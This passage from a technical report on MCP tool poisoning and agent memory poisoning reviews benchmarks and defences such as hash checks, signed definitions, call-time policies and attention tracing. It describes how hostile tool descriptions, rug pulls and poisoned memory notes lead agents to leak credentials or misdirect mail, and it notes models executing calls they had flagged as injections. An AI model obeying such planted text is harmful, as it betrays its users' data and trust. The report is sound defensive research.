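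Wang and colleagues found that instructions don't transfer well in the other direction either. They took attack texts written for tool results, from the older InjecAgent benchmark, and put them in tool descriptions. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B followed them in 0.1% of trials, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. They think this is because tool results, as the newest text in the prompt, are more prominent than descriptions. That contradicts Invariant's explanation, but neither group tested its explanation directly. The two observations are compatible, and they suggest that a good result against hostile descriptions is weak evidence of safety against hostile tool results.

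### Why nobody has to call the poisoned tool

The host puts every connected server's tool descriptions into one prompt, so the model reads the trivia tool's description even when the user only wants to send a message. The model may then apply the instructions in that description to any tool it can use.

*Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this *line jumping* because the malicious server acts before anyone invokes a tool. Most permission checks apply to the call, which comes later. In the WhatsApp attack, the user was asked to approve a call to a trusted tool and had no reason to think about the trivia server.

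An unused server therefore remains a risk while it is connected. Disconnecting it removes its tool descriptions from future prompts but does not delete anything the agent has already saved in memory.

### The first large measurement

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. MCPTox, the August 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, was the first large-scale attempt to measure this. It uses 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each server, the researchers used language models to draft harmless user requests and matching poisoned tools, then checked by hand that one of the server's genuine tools could carry out the harmful action. Each of the resulting 1,348 test cases gave the model being tested the server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request.

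The effective descriptions combined a condition for when to act, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. People reviewing descriptions by hand can look for this pattern. For example, a time zone converter's description shouldn't need instructions about what must happen before every email. Adding stock phrases from older prompt injections raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points, so a poisoned description doesn't have to look like a classic attack.

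Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user had requested, as in Dana's case, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% for attacks that presented an unrelated harmful call as a routine background check. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the chosen tool still fits the request.

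Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, explicitly rejected fewer than 3% of the attacks. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction, and in 18.9% of failures the model tried to call the poisoned tool. MCPTox counts these calls as failed attacks because the attacks are meant to work through genuine tools. But a call to a poisoned tool can send data to the tool's owner, as in the calculator attack, so the benchmark may understate the danger.

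Wang and colleagues also concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, for example, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Their conclusion was reasonable for the models available in mid-2025, but several newer models don't fit it.

### Seven finished applications

MCPTox tested models, but most people use an agent through an application with its own instructions, approval dialogs and checks. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven such applications, which they call MCP clients, for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, published in March 2026.

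The four attacks were attempts to read credentials with a version of Invariant's calculator, secretly log every tool call, create a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a remote script. "Partial" means the attack worked to some extent but met a warning or limitation.

| Client | Reading files | Logging | Phishing link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
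| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions at all when a server was added, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partially. Some of the "safe" results had little to do with security design. The researchers found that Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the phishing test because they couldn't create disguised links in a text terminal.

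Huang and colleagues' data only weakly support their claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Cursor, the worst performer, ran on its default selection of several models. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran only on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three safe results and one partial. With the same model, then, these three clients differed only in which attack partly succeeded.

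The researchers report that Cursor and Cline ran the remote script "when explicitly instructed", so these two failures may partly reflect obedience to the user. All seven applications may have changed since 2025.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Shaikh and Montaruli separated the effect of the model from that of the software around it by running the same attacks through many combinations of the two. They used 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software configurations (11 agent frameworks and, for comparison, a plain connection to OpenAI's API). They ran the tests on 22–24 July 2026.

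Each test connected an agent to a genuine server, which offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server, which offered the poisoned tools. The agent had access to a folder containing a made-up secret. The researchers ran a *canary server*, which stood in for the attacker's machine and logged every request it received. They then gave the agent a harmless task.

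An attack counted as successful if the canary server received a request or if the agent issued a tool call that matched the attack, for example one containing the canary's address or the secret. A call that the model wrote but the framework never issued didn't count. This criterion is stricter than MCPTox's, which was based only on what the model wrote.

#### What the 22.9% means

The 12 configurations, 18 models and 45 scenarios make 9,720 combinations. Of these, 237 ended in an error and 268 were skipped. More than two-thirds of the skipped tests were left out because some frameworks don't support the interface that GPT-5.5 requires. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that were judged, or 22.9%. Dividing by all 9,720 combinations would give 21.7%, but that would count errors and skipped tests as cases where the agent resisted.

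The errors make little difference to the overall rate, which would be 22.4% if every error counted as resistance and 24.9% if every error counted as a successful attack. A second full run gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first, and 93.5% of individual combinations had the same outcome in both runs.

Shaikh and Montaruli grade the successes by strength of evidence. The last column of this table converts their counts into shares of all judged tests.

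| Evidence | Tests | Share of successes | Share of judged tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a matching tool call, but the canary server received nothing | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The canary server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The canary server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 1 in 36 tests. A real attacker would probably achieve a higher rate. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases in the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker would own that server and receive whatever the arguments contained. Another 290 cases were file reads that involved no network connection, so they don't count as theft. The true rate of harm is between 2.8% and 22.9%, and the data are not enough to narrow that range.

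#### Differences between models

Success rates varied enormously between models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Judged tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
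| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The highest rate here was 49.7%, compared with 72.8% in MCPTox, although the two studies used different attacks and definitions of success. Newer Claude models were much more resistant than older ones, which goes against the idea that capable models are easier to attack. But attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against its predecessor, so a newer model isn't automatically safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the provider's investment in safety training explains most of the variation, which is plausible, but they couldn't test it. They also note that some models may have seen these published attacks during training, so new attacks might succeed more often.

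A model that seldom calls tools correctly can also look resistant to attacks. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. They didn't measure how often each model completed its task when there was no attack.

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description as its reason in 223 of its judged tests, or about 42%. No model in MCPTox reached a rate of 3%.

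A model that recognises an attack may still carry it out. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model identified the instruction as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they suggest a simple check. The host could read the model's text before carrying out its calls, and hold any call that follows text identifying an injection.

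#### Differences between frameworks

Most frameworks made little difference on average. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any framework's code. The other three differed because of how they handle tools:

- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing request that an attack needed. The model still wrote the harmful call, so a different setup could have carried it out.
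- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** rejects tools from different servers that have the same name. This blocked 250 tests before the model was involved. Without them, its rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the others.
- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code and does little checking of tool calls. Shaikh and Montaruli think this format bypasses safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

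For a typical model, though, the gap between the best and worst of the nine similar configurations was about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. A company that has already chosen a model should therefore test it in the framework it plans to use. Still, the broad finding has some outside support. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper on defences for single agents, cites a separate study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variance in results.

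#### Differences between attacks

Instructions in ordinary tool descriptions succeeded in 27.2% of tests, a fairly solid figure because it covers 26 scenarios. Many of the other categories appear to cover only one scenario each, including the most successful, an attack on how the agent fills in arguments (51.9%). Instructions hidden in tool annotations succeeded in 24.3% of tests, despite the MCP specification's rule on untrusted annotations. Text hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 tests.

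The study provides less evidence about changes during a session. A scenario named after dynamic tool registration only included a claim about such a change in a description and didn't add a tool while the agent was running, so its 3.8% success rate doesn't measure how often rug pulls succeed. Each test also consisted of a single user request, so attacks that build up over a longer conversation may behave differently.

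All of these rates assume that the user has already connected a malicious server, and they don't measure how often that happens. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, but that figure doesn't measure how many people use those servers.

### Who should fix it?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations before publishing. All five were rejected, for these reasons:

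| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP software development kit | A server can change a tool after approval | The host should review tool calls, since an attacker would control any notice of a change |
| LangChain, first report | The framework passes on tool information without checking it | The library should pass the information on exactly as it receives it, and is the wrong place for validation |
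| LangChain, second report | The framework skips a check of tool inputs against their schema | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | A server can change a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | The framework accepts poisoned tools | This is trusted configuration, and users should vet outside servers as they would any other service |

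(AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the framework in the tests. deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.)

Some of these reasons are sound. A malicious server may not announce a change, so notices from the server can't be the main protection. Libraries also normally pass data through unchanged and leave security decisions to the application. Microsoft and deepset are right that connecting a server involves trusting its owner, but a rug pull exploits that trust, and vetting a server once doesn't protect against changes its owner makes later.

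Reviewing tool calls doesn't always protect users. In both of Invariant's demonstrations, the user reviewed the call and approved it because the dialog didn't show the part that would have revealed the attack. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones.

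## How can a monitor detect a poisoned tool?

Shaikh and Montaruli found no agent framework that deliberately checks tool descriptions, so defenders have to add these checks themselves. The host can inspect a description when it first arrives, compare it with the approved version at every later load, and check each tool call before running it. Whoever runs the model can also measure which parts of the prompt influenced a call. Dana's time zone converter is a hard case because its description was harmless when she connected it and the agent never calls it.

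### Inspecting the description

The check that takes the least compute is a search for suspicious patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, for example, applies three rules when a tool first loads. It caught 44% of their attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the harmless descriptions, which came from ten public MCP servers.

| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
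|---|---|---|
| A command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of these | 20 | 9 |

The first rule accounts for every detection, and the other two only added false alarms. Without them, the scanner would have caught the same 20 scenarios with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The length rule also penalises developers who follow Anthropic's advice to write detailed descriptions.

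Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool on the same server for a good reason, such as recommending a more suitable file reader. In shadowing, the other tool is often on a different server. A rule that flags only references to tools on other servers might avoid most of these false alarms, although Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test one.

The scanner missed 25 scenarios. Some put the hostile text outside the description, for example in a tool's result, where no description scanner would find it. Others used text that the rules didn't cover, such as a statement of policy, a language other than English or invisible characters. Missing the invisible text did no harm in this study because those attacks never worked. But the scanner also missed the attack on how an agent fills in arguments, the category with the highest success rate. The scanner rejected 44% of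 the scenarios, but that doesn't mean it would prevent 44% of the successful attacks.

A classifier that reads the whole description depends less on particular phrases. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) tested several, including BERT, a small language model that interprets each word using the words around it. The study found no single feature that reliably marks a hostile description, and concluded that classification depends on the overall context. It also calls pattern rules "largely obsolete", which seems premature because rules take little compute and an analyst can see exactly why one fired. A more complex detector's performance can also vary greatly with its settings.

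*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares two configurations of a detector on 1,116 examples of tool poisoning. The first caught 59.9% and the second caught 96.9%. On harmless items, the first raised 92 false alarms and the second raised 178, with only 35 items triggering both. Raising the second configuration's threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, because it would have removed about as many correct detections as false alarms.

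Some of those false alarms were correct detections of mislabeled records. In a sample of eight records from the harmless set, two were anomalous, and one was a request to build software for hijacking a vehicle's controls, which the detector had correctly flagged. Eight records are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a defender should read some of the flagged items before trusting a published false-positive rate.

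Some scanners use a large language model to judge a tool's description. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that one such scanner, Cisco AI Defense, labelled legitimate tools as unsafe because it judges tools by their descriptions and not their code. An honest description of a tool that deletes files will sound dangerous. VIPER-MCP analyses the code, tests suspected flaws by running it, and raised no false alarms on the study's harmless servers. However, it looks for a different problem, code that lets untrusted input reach a dangerous operation. Dana's converter could have flawless code, and analysing that code wouldn't reveal the instruction about her mail.

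These results also come from attacks that were not tuned to evade the detector. Shaikh and Montaruli cite work in which tool descriptions optimised against a detector mostly evaded it.

### Detecting a change

An initial scan can't catch a later edit like the converter's, but the host can detect it by comparing hashes:

1. **Record the approved version.** When Dana connects the server, the host retrieves each tool's full definition, arranges the fields in a fixed order and computes a hash, say `0c12`. (Real hashes are much longer.) It shows Dana the text and saves the text and hash with her approval.
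2. **Compare at each load.** The next time the server sends its list of tools, the host computes the hash again. If the result is still `0c12`, the tool loads as usual.
3. **Hold back a changed version.** If the result is `e3d9`, the host keeps the new definition out of the prompt and shows Dana the old and new text side by side.
4. **Ask again.** If Dana approves the change, `e3d9` becomes the new reference. Otherwise the tool stays disconnected.

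The hash should cover everything in the tool definition that reaches the model, including argument descriptions and annotations, because attacks have succeeded through those fields too. Hashing the fields in a fixed order prevents a false alarm when a server sends the same fields in a different order.

The host also has to keep the hash between sessions. Shaikh and Montaruli found that all twelve configurations they tested request the tool list at most once per session, so a session never has two lists to compare. In Invariant's WhatsApp attack, the description changed the second time the server started. None of the frameworks compares successive versions, although doing so requires no language model and adds almost no delay.

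The host compares the text it received, so it doesn't depend on a change notice from the server. It would detect a hostile version even if the server sent that version only to Dana.

A hash check can't distinguish a corrected typo from a hostile instruction, because both change the hash. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test change detection, so their study doesn't show how many honest updates would trigger a review prompt. Users who get many prompts may stop reading them. Showing only the changed sentences would make review easier, and the host could run a scanner on those sentences first.

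### What a signature adds

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding digital signatures to MCP through an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. A tool's publisher signs the definition with a private key, and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key before showing the tool to the user or the model. The signature covers the description, the schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs.

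The client then compares the definition with the last version the user approved. If the version number is new, the client asks the user to approve it. If the version number is the same but the hash has changed, the client logs possible tampering and asks the user again. If the version is older, someone may be trying to bring back a definition with a known flaw, and the client can warn about it or block it. In an extended design, an identity provider issues a token for each version of a tool and can revoke the token if the publisher turns out to be compromised.

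Bhatt and colleagues say that this counters both tool poisoning and rug pulls, but by "tool poisoning" they mostly mean a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one. A signature prevents impersonation as long as the publisher's key stays secret. It doesn't prevent tool poisoning in this report's sense, because the converter's owner can sign a hostile description as easily as a harmless one.

Hash and signature checks can miss a rug pull, in which a provider changes a tool after it has been approved. In the ETDI paper's example, a wallpaper tool gains approval, and its provider later changes the code on the server so that the tool searches the user's documents, while keeping the old version number. If the tool's definition also stays the same, its hash and signature remain valid. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts, but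 the tool could start reading documents without changing that contract, and a dishonest provider has no reason to report the change.

The paper includes pseudo-code and describes a demonstration, but it doesn't measure detection or how users respond to repeated approval requests. Tool publishers and client developers would both have to adopt the scheme and manage its keys. The NSA also recommends signing MCP messages in general, setting expiry times and protecting against replayed messages. These measures help against someone who alters or repeats a message on its way to Dana, but not against the converter's owner, who is the legitimate sender.

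Neither hashes nor signatures help if the first version of the text was already poisoned. Dana would approve it, and the host would store its hash as the reference. After that, the comparison would raise an alarm only if the owner edited the text, including when the edit removed the malicious instruction.

### Checking the call

The converter's instruction does no harm until the agent acts on it, so the host can check the agent's tool call at that point without having to recognise hostile text. The host compares the chosen tool, its arguments and the destination of the data with Dana's request and a stated policy, and refuses a call that goes beyond them.

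The policy is easy to get wrong. A rule that allows mail only to addresses Dana has typed would block her reply to Priya, because Dana typed only Priya's name and the agent found the address in a search result. A better rule would allow a reply to the sender of the message Dana asked about and hold mail to anyone else. That would stop the hidden copy, provided the rule also covers the blind-copy field.

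Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine for such decisions. Before each call, the engine receives the tool's identity, the action, the resource and context such as the user and the time of day, then permits or denies the call. They also suggest rules about which tools may call which others, but those rules wouldn't help Dana because the converter influenced the mail tool without appearing in the sequence of calls.

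The NSA recommends checking arguments against a schema, expected ranges and the intended context. Checking against the schema alone wouldn't have stopped Invariant's calculator attack, because the attacker wrote the schema and included the free-text field that carried the stolen key. A size limit set by the host might have stopped it.

#### Eight rules for every call

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tests a stricter version of this idea. The basic unit is a *grant*, a structured record of who may perform which operation on which resource, and until when. A call passes only if an active grant matches the caller, the operation and the resource. Liu expands this into eight security invariants, which are rules that must hold even when the model follows a hostile instruction:

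1. Text such as a tool description can't create a grant.
2. A user's approval counts only if a matching grant exists.
3. The system determines which resource a call will really use and ignores any misleading label from the caller.
4. A grant works only for the person who holds it, including someone with properly delegated access.
5. A grant covers only the stated operation and resource, and stops working when it expires or someone revokes it.
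6. When the runtime moves protected data, it checks the data's label against what the destination may receive.
7. Each refusal leaves a record linked to that particular attempt.
8. An approval applies to one request and works only once.

Under the second rule, if Dana clicked "allow" in a dialog that showed only part of the call, her click wouldn't authorise the extra recipient.

Liu built two independent controllers that enforce all eight rules. One, HCP, manages tasks and protected data in a single runtime, while the other is a gateway with an access-control list. Liu compared them with ordinary connection-level controls, such as ownership checks, approval prompts and a description scan that only warns. The test used 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows.

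| Configuration | Violations stopped | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on calls | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Connection-level controls | 7 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same, with a description scan that blocks | 9 of 18 | 23 of 25 |
| The same, with all high-risk approvals declined | 14 of 18 (1 inconclusive) | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway with all eight rules | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

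The perfect scores show that both controllers implement the rules correctly. They aren't evidence of the detection rate in real use, because Liu designed the violations around the same properties that the controllers enforce. Many of the violations also have little to do with poisoned descriptions, and six concern protocol details or reused approvals. The middle rows are more informative about common practice. Making the description scan block stopped two more violations but also one more legitimate workflow, and declining every risky request prevented almost half of the legitimate work.

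#### Results with live models

Liu also ran the controllers with live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging. The hostile text was in tool results rather than tool descriptions, but this makes little difference to a check whose only input is the tool call.

One of the two models, gpt-6.1-sol, read the hostile text in 141 of 144 sessions and never acted on it. The other, deepseek-v4-pro, achieved four of the attacker's goals, including a money transfer, when nothing checked its calls. With the controllers in place, it made ten calls aimed at the attacker's goals, and the controllers blocked all ten. This is encouraging, but only three tasks had different outcomes with the controllers, too few for a statistically significant difference.

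The harm to ordinary work was clearer. In a follow-up with three other models and no hostile text, agents completed 68 of 69 sessions (99%) without a controller, 60 of 68 (88%) with the gateway and 59 of 67 (88%) with HCP. In the first experiment, the controllers blocked 40 calls unrelated to any attack, mostly because a date, title or channel name differed from the expected one.

Liu later examined 241 refused write operations from both experiments and found only one that would have had the same effect as the expected action, so these refusals were rarely due to formatting differences alone. Some of the refused operations may still have been harmless, since a user might be happy with a different meeting title.

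The grants in these experiments came from the benchmark's own correct solutions. Dana's company has no such solutions for her requests, so it would have to write broader rules. Those rules would probably block legitimate work less often but also let more attacks through.

#### Data sent to a permitted destination

A grant can establish that an agent may write to an address, but not that the text it sends is safe. Liu tested this with real MCP servers. Both controllers blocked a write to a file the agent had no grant for, but delivered a secret to a permitted file or web address when the agent included it as an ordinary argument.

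Two stricter designs stopped that leak. The first, a session budget, refused outside messages once the agent had read something sensitive, so it also refused an unrelated note. The second gave the agent a *handle*, an opaque reference to the secret, and the runtime checked the labels before moving the content. This design allowed the unrelated note but didn't help when the agent already knew the secret. Neither design worked when the data had a missing or incorrect label.

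Simple rules checked on each call would probably have stopped both of Invariant's attacks. The person using the calculator had no reason to grant access to an SSH key, and the WhatsApp user hadn't named the attacker's number as a recipient. The delay is also small compared with the time a model takes to respond. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds, while a single request to gpt-6.1-sol took 4.6 seconds.

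### Tracing influence inside the model

If the host stops the message with the extra recipient, Dana still doesn't know which text caused it. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify that text by measuring *attention*. As a language model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a numerical weight, which determines how strongly that token contributes to the calculation. A tool's description is suspicious if it receives a lot of attention while the model writes a call to a different tool.

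MindGuard works on a call after the model has written it and before the host runs it:

1. **Divide the text into parts.** The sources are the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier results. The targets are the name of the chosen tool and the values of its arguments. Separating the targets helps because a model may choose the right tool but fill in a hostile argument, as in Dana's case.
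2. **Combine the attention weights.** A model calculates attention in many layers. MindGuard combines them and gives the middle layers more weight.
3. **Remove misleading tokens.** Some tokens attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. MindGuard finds tokens with high total attention spread very evenly, and discards them.
4. **Measure each link.** For each source and target, it adds up the squares of the attention weights. A hundred weights of 0.01 add up to 1, twice as much as a single weight of 0.5. Their squares add up to only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the single strong link, so squaring reduces the background noise.
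5. **Calculate a ratio.** For each tool that the model didn't call, MindGuard divides its influence by the combined influence of the user's request and the called tool's own description. It raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose the links to `send_mail`'s arguments have strengths of 0.45 from the converter, 0.20 from Dana's request and 0.10 from the mail tool's description. The ratio is 0.45 / (0.20 + 0.10), or 1.5. With a threshold of 0.5, MindGuard would flag the call and name the converter as the source.

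Identifying the source can also fix some policies that are checked at call time. Wang and colleagues give the example of CaMeL, a defence that plans from trusted text and tracks where each value came from. If CaMeL's planner reads a poisoned description, it may write the attacker's address into the plan, and CaMeL then records that address as coming from the user. A rule that recipients must come from the user would let the message through. MindGuard would instead link the address to the poisoned description.

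#### What the 94–99% means

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five small open models, running two of them both with and without reasoning, for seven settings in total. They took the poisoned calls from successful attacks in MCPTox, which several of the same researchers wrote. They report 94–99% average precision.

*Average precision* summarises precision across all possible thresholds, so the share of correct alerts at the threshold a defender chooses may differ. The 94–99% figure also comes from comparing poisoned calls with harmless calls from a dataset with no poisoned descriptions. When a poisoned description was present during the harmless calls but hadn't affected them, average precision was about 82–98%.

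The mix of test cases matters too. For Phi-4, one of the models, the test had 676 poisoned calls and 420 clean ones, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a precision of 62%. Attacks are presumably far rarer in ordinary use, which would lower the precision. The results at fixed thresholds are easier to interpret. These are for Qwen3-8B without reasoning:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | Clean calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged with a poisoned description present |
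|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 7.5% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

MindGuard's results are strong, but they come from only 68 poisoned calls and 479 clean ones. Even with no false alarms in 479 calls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%. When MindGuard correctly detected an attack, it named the right tool 95–100% of the time. It added less than a second per call and needed no extra model calls.

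The alarms about harmless calls in the table's last column are mistakes, but they are less worrying than they look because Dana did have a poisoned tool connected. False alarms from unpoisoned tools that refer to each other could be a bigger nuisance, since MindGuard treats strong influence from any uncalled tool as suspicious.

MindGuard also excludes calls to the poisoned tool itself, on the grounds that ordinary permission checks can handle them. In the calculator attack, it might therefore catch the agent reading the SSH key but miss the later call that sent the key to the calculator's owner. Its ratio covers tool descriptions but not tool results, and Wang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work. They also acknowledge that attention isn't strictly causal, so a high ratio is evidence about the source but not proof.

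MindGuard is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs the model's internal attention weights. A model provider or a company running an open model can get these, but Dana's employer can't if it uses a commercial model through an API. For most companies, hash comparison and call-time rules are a better place to start, because the host can apply both without the provider's help.

| Method | Access needed | Attacks covered | Measured errors |
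|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Tool definitions | Hostile descriptions with wording that the rules anticipate | Shaikh and Montaruli: missed 25 of 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions |
| Layered detector | Tool definitions and other text | Hostile descriptions and other injected instructions | *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*: missed 40% or 3% of poisoned examples, with 92 or 178 false alarms, depending on the configuration |
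| Hash comparison | Tool definitions and the saved approval | Changes to a definition after approval, but not a hostile first version | No measurements; honest updates also trigger it |
| Signed definitions | Publishers' keys, and support from servers and clients | Impersonation, tampering and unapproved versions, but not a hostile publisher's first version | Bhatt and colleagues report none |
| Call-time policy | Every call before it runs, and a set of grants | Calls that exceed the grants, whatever text caused them | Liu: no errors in 43 scripted cases; completion of harmless live tasks fell from 99% to 88% |
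| MindGuard | The model's internal attention weights | Calls to one tool under the influence of another tool's description | Wang and colleagues: with Qwen3-8B at a threshold of 0.9, missed 8.8% of poisoned calls and flagged none of 479 clean ones |

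## How is an agent's memory manipulated, and how does it drift?

A note that Dana's assistant saved because of the time zone converter's description will remain after the converter is disconnected, and comparing hashes of tool definitions won't find the note. An attacker can use such a note to influence the agent weeks after it read the hostile text. Notes can also become wrong without an attacker, because many agents keep rewriting their own memories.

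### From a brochure to a misdirected invoice

Dana asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure. One sentence in it mentions, as if this were common knowledge, that Dana's department now sends its invoices to a certain outside address. The attack then has four steps:

1. **Input.** The assistant opens the brochure with a file tool, and the text enters the prompt as a tool result.
2. **Storage.** The assistant's instructions tell it to save useful facts about Dana's work. It saves a note with the address but doesn't record where the address came from.
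3. **Retrieval.** Three weeks later, Dana asks the assistant to send an invoice to accounts. The program finds the note and adds it to the prompt.
4. **Action.** The model calls `send_mail` with the address from the note.

By then, the note looks like something Dana might have told the assistant herself. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the problem this way: agents build memories from untrusted web pages, emails and files, then treat those memories as trusted knowledge when they retrieve them. Current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. An attacker needs to write a poisoned memory successfully only once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the prompt every time it acts.

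As with the poisoned instruction file in AgentLoupe's test, an investigator has to link the two sessions to find the source.

The attack can fail at storage, retrieval or action, so a high storage rate doesn't mean that the attack usually succeeds. If an agent stores half of all hostile records and later acts on a fifth of those, the attack succeeds one time in ten.

### How an attacker gets a record stored

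An attacker with direct write access can edit the memory store. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an earlier attack of this kind, AgentPoison, which plants hostile examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base. The agent retrieves them whenever a chosen trigger appears in a user's instruction. Dash and colleagues argue that few real attackers would have such access. Direct edits are also the kind of manipulation that conventional monitoring is most likely to detect. If a program other than the assistant changes a memory file, an endpoint sensor can record the change. If the memory is in a hosted database, the database can log which account changed it.

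MINJA (Memory Injection Attack) manipulates an agent's memory without needing write access to it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only send an agent queries and read its replies. The agent keeps records of past tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples. The attacker's queries lead it to store records that will misdirect its reasoning when someone later asks about a subject the attacker has chosen.

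MINJA's reported success rates are over 95% for injection and 70% for the attack itself. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, point out that these rates came from idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on agents that work with health records and found that legitimate memories already stored made it much less effective. This is probably because an agent retrieves only a few records at a time, so a hostile record has to compete with legitimate ones on the same subject. The original rates are therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable an agent is once it has accumulated many legitimate memories.

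MINJA is also mainly a threat to agents whose memory is shared by several people. Outsiders could send queries to a customer service agent that learns from every conversation, but not to Dana's personal assistant.

Poisoning through documents or tool results requires the least access, because the attacker only has to get the agent to read some text. *Hidden in Memory* studies documents, web pages and code repositories that cause an assistant to store a made-up memory about its user, which can stay dormant and resurface in several later conversations. *MemoryGraft* plants records of supposedly successful past work, which the agent then imitates. The records need no special trigger, since any similar task can cause the agent to retrieve them.

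*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) presents GhostWriter, another attack of this type, and defences that restrict what an agent saves and screen what it retrieves. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, GhostWriter got its records into memory about 98% of the time, and the agents later activated them about 60% of the time.

Many tests use a short history, which could make a poisoned record unusually prominent. *MemoryDojo* (2026) uses longer histories, running agents through 155 sequences of sessions and introducing the poison through tool results. In 93 sequences, the agent does one kind of work. Another 31 mix four kinds and last up to 60 sessions, and the remaining 31 add a long record of harmless conversations before the mixed work. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, although the effects varied.

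### Why some agents are easier to poison

Dash and colleagues classify attacks by *write channel*, meaning the way a record gets into long-term memory. They identify four:

- The agent reads an instruction to save something and stores it as given.
- The system prompt includes a standing policy, such as saving relevant information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The agent compacts a long history, and the model's summary goes into memory.
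- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure, called a *skill*.

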